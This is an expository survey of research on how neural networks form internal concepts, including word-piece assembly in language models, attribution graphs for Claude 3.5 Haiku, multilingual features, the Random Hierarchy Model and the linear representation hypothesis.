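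Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how the pieces combine. They split words that Llama 2 normally receives whole, so that they could use the model's vector for the intact word as a reference. Near the end of the network, they compared this reference with the vector at the last piece using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", and 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

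"Error" and "poor" both end in the piece "or", so any difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can carry it to the second. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "err" and "or", but replaced the second layer's attention output at "or" with the output saved from a run on "po" and "or". This moved the final vector towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between the failed word and the successful one. On a slightly different measure that also works for ordinary phrases, it closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

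Pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", help isolate the MLP's contribution. Attention delivers nearly the same signal to both words, and swapping that signal closed 1% of the gap, while swapping the MLP's output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in a weak signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP's step as retrieving a word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they increased the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. This evidence doesn't seem decisive, since gradually adding a retrieved entry could also produce a smooth curve.

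The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, within the first 6 to 30% of layers. They took one to five layers in models with rotary position embeddings, which encode the relative distances between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate code for each absolute position.

A model can fail to assemble word pieces into the right concept even when the text is clear. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model continues with words such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model continues with "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". The concept the model forms therefore depends on how the word is split as well as on the text. It is unclear how far this applies to rare words and names, because they always arrive in pieces, with no intact version to compare.

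### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Following a concept beyond this stage requires features and the connections between them. A sparse autoencoder can supply features at two layers, but the MLP between them mixes its inputs non-linearly, which makes it hard to say how much one feature contributed to another. A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

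a^ℓ = φ(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

where x^ℓ is the model's vector at that layer and φ sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder approximates the MLP's output as

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}.

Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as for a sparse autoencoder, with the error summed over layers.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs produces a replacement model. For a single prompt, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its vectors. They add an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Only φ is then non-linear. Before φ acts, the value h_t of a target feature t is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and a source feature s contributes

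A(s→t) = a_s · ∂h_t/∂a_s.

Suppose a feature for smallness has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to h_t. Suppose also that a feature for French has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation subtracts 0.25. They contribute 1.5 and −0.5. With no other contributions, h_t is 1, and the target becomes active if its threshold is below 1.

These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand.

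### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. In one case study, they gave it the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The English version was "The opposite of 'small' is", followed by an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be a word such as "large" in English, "grand" in French or "大" in Chinese.

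The three graphs are broadly similar. At the word for "small", early features respond to its connection with size. In the French sentence, the model has to assemble "contraire" ("opposite") from several tokens before the word can activate multilingual features. At the final token, features for antonyms become active in the middle layers and help convert "small" into features that promote words for "large". These features respond in many languages. Other features track the language of the text, including some that respond to an opening quotation mark in French or Chinese text. These language features activate output features for the same language, so the French prompt leads to "grand" rather than "large".

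Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing each part separately in Claude itself, not in the replacement model.

| Part of the task | Features changed | Replacement | Resulting next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features, middle layers, final token | Synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Size features, early layers, the word for "small" | Temperature features | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
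| Language | Language-detection features, first few layers, final token | Those of another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and temperature features came from English prompts, yet they also worked in French and Chinese. This is stronger evidence for shared concepts than similar-looking graphs, because a feature that stood only for the English word "hot" would be unlikely to make the model produce a French antonym. To swap antonym for synonym, however, the researchers used six times the activation that the features had in the synonym prompt, and the output changed at about four times. The experiment shows that these features can redirect the computation, but not that their ordinary activation would be enough.

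The overlap is also incomplete. Of 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. Different languages may therefore rely on somewhat different features within the same group.

The method leaves out an important step because it freezes attention, and the antonym features seem to act partly by changing which tokens attention draws on. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended attribution graphs to explain attention patterns. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, describes attention heads that match words across languages and across antonyms, the kind of component the missing step would need.

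The replacement model is also approximate in other ways. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement using the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

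A cross-layer transcoder can also show the wrong number of steps in a computation, which matters for studying what happens at each depth. On a prompt that paired capitals with countries, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. If the original model builds up the concept gradually, this simpler graph leaves out the intermediate steps.

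### How much the middle layers share

To see whether the antonym example was typical, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features became active on paragraphs about many topics and on their translations. For each layer, they measured overlap by dividing the number of features active on both versions by the number active on at least one. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and small near the input and output. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, although Chinese shares almost no tokens with them.

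Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, controlled the training data as well. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and scored each transcoder feature by how evenly its activations were spread over the languages:

H(f) = −Σ_l p_l log p_l,

where p_l is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. Divided by log 5, the score is 0 for a feature active in one language, about 0.43 for one split evenly between two, and 1 for one spread evenly over all five. In the 12-layer models, the average rose towards the middle and fell again, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training data.

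Translation changes vocabulary and grammar together. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, separated grammar from meaning in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "We can barely see the stars" and nearly the same meaning as "The rules must be followed with care". Using about 2,000 sentences, they tested whether sentences that lie close together in a layer have partners, either grammatical matches or paraphrases, that also lie close together. A score of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the nearest neighbours coincide. Grammatical matches scored above 0.7 at every layer, as long as the comparison preserved word order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their scores dropped clearly only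 at the last layer.

They then tried to remove each kind of information. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages, which leaves roughly what the translations have in common, and subtracted that direction from the English vector. For grammar, they averaged over other sentences with the same pattern. The table gives the best result at any layer for a probe that identifies the grammatical pattern and for a search that succeeds if the correct paraphrase is among its top three results.

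| Direction removed | Grammatical pattern | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Meaning of an unrelated sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Grammar | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Grammar of an unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing meaning left the grammar probe's accuracy unchanged, and removing grammar helped the search slightly. The separation isn't complete, because removing grammar made paraphrases less similar on the neighbour measure. The averages also capture at most about 40% of a vector's squared length in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues didn't intervene while the model was generating text, so they didn't test whether it uses this information.

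### Whether the shared features are English

A shared representation could be English, with the model in effect translating everything into English and back. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues converted vectors from the middle layers into tokens as if the vectors came from the last layer, and found that English words appeared in earlier layers than words in the target language. Schut and colleagues reported a similar bias toward English in 2025.

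Harrasse and colleagues tested whether English was necessary by training a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. The multilingual score followed the same rise and fall, peaking in layers 5 and 6 of 12, so English can't have created the shared features in that model. The mix of training languages still affected shared features, since the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77% to 84% as the proportion of English in the data increased.

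In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the bias towards English is clearest in the connections to the output. The multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on separate output features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but English is the default output. A concept can therefore be shared across languages while its links to words still reflect which language was most common in training.

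Late features strongly influence which language the model produces. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, a few of these features were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their own language. Switching them off and adding those of another language made the right word in the new language much more likely, although making it the top prediction usually took further changes. Sharing representations in the middle layers didn't guarantee equal performance across languages. The tokenizer often cut Arabic words into small fragments, and the model used its layers up to layer 3 to reassemble them.

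### Exceptions to the order

The three stages are a tendency, and not every model follows them exactly. In DeepSeek-V3, grammar stays readable throughout the layers instead of giving way to meaning. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the similarity of paraphrases rises earlier and then dips. The four-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained showed no rise and fall in multilingual features, and some of their circuits already linked words with the same meaning across languages in the first layer. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the middle layers carried relations independent of vocabulary, but the exact curves differed between architectures.

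The size of the middle peak depends on what a study counts as meaning. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for a linear projection in which distances between vectors match distances between words. They measured the distance between nouns by counting steps in WordNet, a database that files "cat" under "animal". The correlation rose and fell across layers, with a maximum of 0.29 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.41 in Llama 2 13B. For grammatical distances within a sentence, the same models reached 0.81 and 0.82. A model may therefore recognise paraphrases without arranging nouns as WordNet does.

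The "emergence" in the title refers to change over the course of training rather than across layers. A speech model first formed representations of speech sounds, then a partial representation of noun meaning, and then representations of grammar. Acevedo and colleagues found a different order in the text model Pythia 6.9B, where grammar appeared very early in training and meaning built up later.

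Orhan and colleagues also found that speech models trained on music or environmental sounds did about as well on the noun test as those trained on English speech, which is a reason to distrust some of the scores for meaning. "Dog" and "hunting dog" are close in meaning but also sound alike, so a model can place them together without representing dogs. Text models have a similar problem in their early layers. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes for an emotion and its components sometimes reached high accuracy very early in the network but did poorly when applied to later layers. The study suggests that the early probes detected surface cues such as sentence length.

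## How networks learn to treat different details as the same thing

A network that recognises owls has to ignore differences in pose and lighting, but not the differences between an owl and a hawk. It must learn which differences to ignore without being given a list. This learning is hard to study with photographs, because nobody can list all the arrangements of pixels that count as the same wing. Some researchers therefore use artificial data, for which they write the list themselves.

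### A grammar with interchangeable parts

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a method for generating labelled examples through L levels of rules. Each of n_c classes can generate any of m interchangeable groups of s high-level features. Each of those features can generate any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on down to the input. Every level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. The researchers draw the rules at random once and then keep them fixed. The m groups that can stand for the same feature are called synonyms. No group belongs to two features, so a group always identifies the feature above it.

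Take s = 2, L = 3 and v = m = n_c = 10. Let capital letters stand for the upper features, small letters for the middle ones and digits for the input symbols. Class 1 might generate the pair CH, C might generate bf, and b might generate 04. But b could equally have generated 91, or any of eight other pairs, and the class would be the same. After three rounds, the input has d = s^L = 8 symbols. Generating it takes seven choices (one at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom), each with ten options. Each class therefore has 10⁷ possible inputs, and the total is

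n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)) = 10 × 10⁷ = 10⁸.

Eight digits can form exactly 10⁸ sequences, so in this example every sequence belongs to some class.

Someone who knew the rules could classify any of these sequences with three tables of 100 entries, one per level, showing which feature each pair stands for. Replacing pairs with features shortens the input from eight symbols to four, then to two, then to the class. A network is trained on only the digits and the class label, so it has to learn the middle steps.

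### How many examples a network needs

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on grammars of various sizes and recorded how many examples it took to bring the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. The networks needed about n_c · m^L examples, regardless of the vocabulary size. In the example, that is 10 × 10³ = 10,000, or one in every 10,000 possible inputs. A fourth level would raise the number of examples needed to 100,000 and the number of possible inputs from 10⁸ to 10¹⁶. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results.

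Two-layer networks did far worse. In tests on inputs of four symbols, the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. If the same is true for eight symbols, a two-layer network would need a sizeable fraction of the 10⁸ possible inputs. Deep networks also failed in the "lazy" training regime, in which the weights hardly move and the features stay close to their random starting point. A deep network's advantage on this task therefore depends on forming new features. This result goes further than the theorems Bengio and colleagues cited, which concern what deep networks can represent, not what they can learn from a limited number of examples.

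### Measuring what a layer ignores

To check whether a trained network treats pairs such as 04 and 91 as the same thing, Cagnetta and colleagues defined synonymic sensitivity:

S_{k,l} = ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(P_l x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²⟩.

Here f_k(x) is the vector at layer k for input x, P_l replaces every level-l group with a randomly chosen synonym, y is an unrelated input, and the angle brackets denote averages. Level 1 is the input. Suppose that swapping synonyms moves the vector by an average squared distance of 0.4, and that the average squared distance between vectors for unrelated inputs is 8. The sensitivity is then 0.4/8 = 0.05, so the swap barely changes the vector. A sensitivity of 1 would mean that swapping synonyms changes the vector as much as replacing the whole input. The denominator is needed because a layer whose vector barely changed for any input would also have a small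 numerator.

As the training set grew, the second layer's sensitivity to swaps in the input, S_{2,1}, fell along an S-shaped curve. Curves from grammars with different numbers of levels and symbols lined up once the researchers divided the number of examples by n_c · m^L. The networks therefore stopped distinguishing synonyms at the sample size where they learned the task. In a three-level grammar with v = m = n_c = 8, layer 2 and later layers ignored level-1 swaps, layer 3 and later layers ignored level-2 swaps, and so on. All these sensitivities fell at about the same sample size.

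A single linear step generally can't treat different details as the same thing. In the worked example, a neuron reading one pair has 20 weights, one for each digit in each position. Those weights would have to satisfy 90 constraints to give the same value to all ten synonyms of every feature.

The internal feature for b is abstract in the sense that ten different pairs count as the same thing. It is also tied to the input, because it depends on one of those pairs being present. Synonymic sensitivity tests this link by changing the input and observing the representation. It doesn't test whether later layers use the feature, although the simultaneous drop in test error suggests that they do.

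### Detecting synonyms by counting

The network can discover synonyms because they have the same relationship to the class labels. The digit pairs 04 and 91 both come from b, and nothing else about the input depends on which one b generates. With unlimited data, the two pairs would therefore appear equally often in each class. Pairs from different features would almost always have different frequencies, because the rules are random and b is more common in some classes than in others.

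With limited data, sampling error can hide these differences. In the worked example, a particular pair occupies the first two positions in about 1 in 100 inputs, so it appears there about 100 times in 10,000 training examples, or about 10 times per class. The grammar gives each class m^L = 1,000 ways of reaching the first pair. These are spread over 100 pairs, so each pair gets about 10 ± √10 of them. A pair's true frequency therefore varies between classes by about 32%, or 3.2 appearances out of 10. Sampling error on a count of 10 is also about √10 ≈ 3.2.

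| Training examples | Average count per class | Real variation between classes | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 32 | 10 |

The real variation and the sampling error are equal at 10,000 examples, which is n_c · m^L. The same calculation gives this formula for any large grammar of this kind, and the formula matches the number of examples the deep networks needed.

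Cagnetta and colleagues also showed how training can turn these counts into features. They analysed a simplified two-layer network that sees only the first group of symbols. After one step of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error, the response of hidden neuron h to a group μ changes by

Δf_h(μ) = Σ_α a_{h,α} [N(μ; α) − N(μ)/n_c] / P,

where N(μ; α) is the number of times the group appears with class α, N(μ) is its total count, P is the number of training examples, and a_{h,α} is the neuron's fixed output weight for that class. The change depends only on counts. As the data grow, synonyms end up with the same counts and therefore the same response. This is an explicit tie to the training data, because a researcher could calculate the feature from a table of frequencies without training a network at all.

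If this account is right, removing the correlations should make the task unlearnable. Cagnetta and colleagues built grammars with the same hierarchy, but with rules that made every group, at every level, equally common in all classes. The simplest case is parity, where the class depends on whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones, and no part of the sequence predicts the class on its own. Convolutional networks matched to the hierarchy still did little better than guessing after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, especially when the vocabulary had more than two symbols. Learning therefore requires both a hierarchy and a statistical relationship between its lower parts and the class.

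### A proof for training one layer at a time

The link between these counts and the behaviour of whole networks at first rested on experiments and simplified calculations. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that gradient descent can teach a convolutional network of L layers these grammars with about m^L examples, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. Their procedure finishes training one layer before it starts the next, beginning at the input. Each layer learns to predict the class from the first group at its level. This gives every group μ a list of probabilities:

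q_μ = (P(class 1 | μ), …, P(class n_c | μ)).

Suppose there are only two classes, and that 04 and 91 both have the list (0.7, 0.3) while 25 has (0.4, 0.6). The next layer then receives nearly the same vector for 04 and 91, and a different one for 25. The network uses what the symbol b predicts about the class as a substitute for b itself, which it never recovers, and the proof shows that this is enough. Between layers, a fixed random non-linear function keeps nearly identical vectors together and moves different ones towards right angles with each other, so that small errors don't build up with depth.

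The proof requires every group to have only one parent, and the lists for different features to differ by a minimum amount. Ren and colleagues verified the second condition for randomly drawn rules in one range of grammar sizes. They also assume that the designer knows the group size s and builds the network to match. The proof doesn't cover training all the layers together, which is how networks are usually trained in practice. It also doesn't show that shallow networks must fail, and the support for that claim is still experiments and heuristic arguments.

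### Learning synonyms without class labels

Language models and many image generators learn without class labels, so they have to identify synonyms from how well one part of the input predicts another. This is impossible in the worked example, because all 10⁸ of its sequences are equally likely and no digit provides information about any other. A network can learn from the inputs alone only if the grammar rules out some sequences.

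Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, used grammars that do. They trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data and can then generate new examples from pure noise. The models learned the rules from the lowest level up, and each further level took about m times as many examples. With a training set of intermediate size, a model generated sequences whose small groups were correct but didn't fit together.

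The classifiers, by contrast, learned all levels at about the same sample size. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) explains the difference by the distance between a group and whatever the network is trying to predict. Each unresolved rule on the path between them multiplies the number of examples needed by m. A class label is at the top of the hierarchy, so the lowest groups are the hardest to learn, and a network with enough data for them also has enough for the rest. When the target is another symbol in the input, higher groups need more data than lower ones.

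Favero and colleagues saw the same order inside their network, a U-Net, which compresses its input and then expands it. As the training set grew, the deeper compressing layers became insensitive to synonyms at higher and higher levels. The model started to follow the rules at one level when it stopped distinguishing synonyms at the level below. The expanding layers gradually became sensitive to synonyms again, because the output has to contain particular symbols. An internal representation can therefore be insensitive to whether b appears as 04 or 91, while the network still produces one of them.

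They also looked for this order in natural data. A diffusion model trained on web text produced a jumble of words after 10⁸ tokens, locally coherent phrases after 10⁹, and longer coherent passages after 10¹⁰. For images, they compared generated pictures with real ones using the layers of a separate image classifier. The match stabilized first in the early layers, which respond to local detail, and later in the deeper ones. Both results fit the theory, but they only describe the models' outputs. Nobody has a list of synonyms for web text or photographs, so they couldn't test whether the models had merged synonyms internally. Other theories might also predict that local structure comes first.

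Predicting raw symbols takes many more examples as hierarchies get deeper. Korchinski and colleagues compared it with methods such as data2vec, in which a network predicts its own internal representation of hidden parts of the input. Once the network has a feature for b, it can use b as a target instead of 04 or 91, so the distance to the target stays the same at every level. In a grammar with v = 20, m = 10 and L = 6 levels, predicting symbols takes about v · m^(L+1) = 200 million examples, while predicting representations takes about v · m³ = 20,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They proved this for a clustering algorithm that recovers every level below the class, and found the same scaling in experiments with data2vec.

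### Ambiguous groups and rare variants

The original grammars are simpler than natural data in several ways. The digit 0 is ambiguous because it can appear in pairs that stand for many features, but the digit next to it always resolves the ambiguity. In the owl sentence, by contrast, the clue to "bank" is "river", which appears several words earlier. The original grammars also divide every input into groups of equal size, so a matched network doesn't have to learn where each group begins.

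In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) removed the second restriction and, with it, part of the first. In their grammars a feature can generate either two or three symbols, so the same stretch of input can divide in more than one way. Similarly, a reader who starts the English sentence "The complex houses soldiers" may take "the complex houses" as a noun phrase before realising that "houses" is the verb.

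Counting still works, but it takes an extra step. Parley and colleagues propose an algorithm that first finds pairs that are clearly correlated with the class. Accidental pairs, which straddle a boundary between two groups, have much weaker correlations when the vocabulary is large. A triple can look informative only because it contains a real pair, so the algorithm subtracts the pairs' contribution before deciding which triples are real. It then replaces the groups with features and repeats the process one level up.

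The theory predicts how the required number of examples grows with the vocabulary and the number of rules. Convolutional networks and transformers with two or three levels matched the predicted growth, but the networks needed very different numbers of examples. With three levels, a network with the possible group sizes built in needed far fewer examples than a transformer, and an ordinary convolutional network fell in between.

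Some of these grammars are so ambiguous that even a perfect parser couldn't always determine the class. The convolutional networks' error levelled off on these grammars at the lowest value possible even with full knowledge of the rules. The probabilities they assigned to the classes were therefore close to the true ones given the evidence.

Natural data also contain common and rare variants. Most photographs of owls show a perched bird from the front, and few show one from below. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) assigns the k-th most common rule a probability proportional to k^−(1+a). After a long initial phase that depends on the hierarchy, the classification error falls gradually as P^(−a/(1+a)), where P is the number of training examples, instead of dropping sharply. With a = 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes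 100 times as many examples. A network therefore probably learns to treat the common forms of a concept as the same long before it includes the rare ones, so there may be no single sample size at which it has learned "owl".

Parley and colleagues' grammars have a fixed number of levels, whereas sentences in natural language can nest clauses to different depths. The grammars' rules are also random, which almost guarantees that different features have different statistics. Natural data were not generated from random rules, so two different things could have nearly the same relationship to the label, and a network that relied on that relationship might merge them. The theory also describes an algorithm, and Parley and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that gradient descent does something similar.

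### Predicting when features appear in photographs

The simplest way to apply the theory to photographs is to guess the size of their grammar. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. With those values, the formula predicts that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 training examples, which is roughly what modern networks need. This match is weak support for the theory because the assumptions are guesses and the predicted range is wide.

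Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, make predictions from measurements of the images instead. Their method, Neural Low-Degree Filtering or Neural LoFi, is a simplified model of how each layer selects features early in training. For the vectors z from the previous layer and labels y, it computes

C = (1/n) Σ y z zᵀ

over n training images and keeps the directions v for which vᵀCv, the average of y(v·z)², is furthest from zero. Suppose y is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and a direction has activations of 2 and −2 on two animals and 1 and −1 on two vehicles. Its average activation is zero for both kinds, so a simple correlation with the label would miss it. But the average of y(v·z)² is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5, because the direction responds more strongly, in one sense or the other, to animals. The method then passes the selected features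 through a random non-linear function and repeats the search in the next layer.

A direction becomes learnable when its true correlation with the label, ρ, is clearly larger than the sampling noise. Dandi and colleagues show that this noise is at most about r√(D/n), where n is the number of training examples, D measures how many directions are left to search, and r is the scale of the largest fluctuations. Both D and r can be estimated from the data. If r were 1 and D were 400, for example, the noise would be 0.2 with 10,000 images and 0.1 with 40,000. A direction with ρ = 0.15 would be lost in the noise at 10,000 images and start to stand out by 40,000. This is the same comparison of signal and noise as in the grammars, but it doesn't need a list of synonyms.

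They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, with the classes grouped into animals and vehicles. They ran a three-layer version of the method on random subsets of the images and compared the directions it found with those from all 60,000 images. The two sets of directions must agree as the subsets approach the full dataset, so the useful measurement is the sample size at which each direction appears. Agreement for individual directions in different layers rose sharply near the predicted sample size.

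This test used Neural LoFi itself rather than a network trained by gradient descent. In a separate comparison, Dandi and colleagues trained a four-layer network one layer at a time, and each layer developed features that overlapped with those Neural LoFi had selected for it. The layers didn't learn in such clear steps when trained together. In other tests, Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training had just begun, but gradient descent did better with longer training and more data. The sample-size predictions are therefore better evidence about early feature learning than about fully trained networks.

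Dandi and colleagues call the directions concepts, but few of them have names. In a convolutional version, the first layer found colour and edge detectors, and one feature came to respond only to more structured patterns in later layers. The criterion doesn't distinguish directions that represent the animal from those that represent its surroundings. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a group is correlated with a class only because the rules make it part of that class. In photographs, a background such as grass can also be correlated with the label, and the method would select it if the correlation were strong enough. The label also influences which differences a network discards. Owls and hawks are both animals, so telling them apart does little to help a network trained only to separate animals from vehicles.

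## When a concept becomes one direction: the roles of inputs and labels

A network can treat ten pairs of digits as one feature because all ten predict the same labels. This doesn't guarantee that a concept takes the same form wherever it appears. Suppose a network classifies pictures of red and blue squares and circles. It could classify every picture correctly without having a single direction for shape. For example, it might separate squares from circles along one direction when the shapes are red and along another when they are blue.

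The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts correspond to directions. A strong version covers every concept, and a weaker one covers only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weaker version and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim that a concept corresponds to a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied a case simple enough to specify all four, and worked out how consistent the direction for shape becomes during training.

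### Measuring consistency across contexts

Their score compares the difference between squares and circles in the two colours. Averaging a layer's vectors over each kind of picture gives four means, and two differences:

u_red = μ(red square) − μ(red circle), u_blue = μ(blue square) − μ(blue circle).

The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

α = u_red · u_blue / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

It is 1 if the two differences point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Yang and colleagues call this consistency across contexts "abstraction".

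To see what lowers α, write the mean for each kind of picture as

μ = m + s p + c r + s c q,

where s is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The vector p is the part of the shape difference that both colours share, and q is the part that reverses with colour. This makes u_red = 2(p + q) and u_blue = 2(p − q). If p = (2, 0) and q = (0, 1), the two differences are (4, 2) and (4, −2), and α is 12/20 = 0.6. Whenever p and q are at right angles,

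α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖q‖²/‖p‖².

The colour difference r does not affect the score, so a layer can represent colour strongly and still have a perfectly consistent direction for shape.

The score comes from neuroscience. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys performing a task that switched between two sets of rules without warning. Just after a picture appeared, a linear classifier trained on every type of trial could identify which rules applied from activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex, with about 90% accuracy. When the researchers trained it on some types of trial and tested it on others, its accuracy fell to chance. This part of the brain encoded which rules applied, but not along a direction shared across types of trial. An ordinary linear probe can't detect this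 problem because it is trained on examples from all the contexts.

The same test works on the coloured shapes. Take u_red as the direction of a probe and use it to classify blue shapes. Along this direction, the means of the blue squares and blue circles are α‖u_blue‖ apart. If the blue vectors are normally distributed along it with standard deviation σ, the error rate is about

Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ),

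where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. With ‖u_blue‖ = 4 and σ = 1, the error rate is 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5, and 50% for α = 0. At α = −0.5 it is 84%, because the probe now points the wrong way.

The formula measures blue shapes from the midpoint between their own two means, so it tests the probe's direction but not its threshold. The threshold could still fail if changing the colour moved every vector towards the square side. A direction could also score 1 if it represented something that accompanied squares in the dataset, such as thicker outlines.

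### How labels can create a shared direction

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear classifier could read any of these divisions from the last hidden layer, but only the two the network had learned to report transferred significantly better than chance to digits the classifier hadn't been trained on. Odd digits don't look alike, so their common direction must have come from the labels.

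In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Johnston and Fusi varied the number of tasks a network learned. Each input contained five underlying variables in scrambled form, and each task divided the inputs according to a different mixture of those variables. When a network was trained on one task, its hidden vectors fell along a single line that represented only the answer. Networks trained on at least as many tasks as there were variables developed a consistent direction for each variable, even though no task required identifying any of them separately.

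In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer and any number of yes-or-no labels. They assume that all combinations of labels are equally common, and that the inputs either have no structure or already resemble the labels to some degree. Every solution that minimises the training objective then has α = 1 for every label, including in ReLU networks. In these solutions, each active hidden neuron responds to one value of one label, and all training examples with the same labels have identical hidden vectors. The layer has a perfectly consistent direction for each concept, but it has discarded everything else about the training examples, the loss of information that Bengio and colleagues warned about.

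Language models have no separate labels for concepts such as gender. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain how next-token prediction can also produce parallel directions. A language model gives context x a vector f(x) and each possible next token y a vector g(y), and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). The logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is therefore

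f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose these odds equal those of "man" against "woman" in every context that leaves gender open. The two differences then have the same dot product with each of those context vectors, so they can differ only by a component at right angles to all of them. In this case, the common direction follows from the statistics of the text.

But Jiang and colleagues also found nearly parallel differences in simulations with random dependencies between concepts, where the odds needn't match. Their second explanation is that when the context settles the gender, the wrong word should have a probability of zero. Training can approach zero but never reach it, so it keeps lengthening the difference between the two word vectors. Gradient descent turns this difference towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin, and that direction is the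 same for every pair of words. They proved that the cosine between the differences for two pairs tends to 1 in a simplified problem with fixed context vectors. If this happens in full models, the differences are parallel partly because of the training method, and word statistics alone can't explain why.

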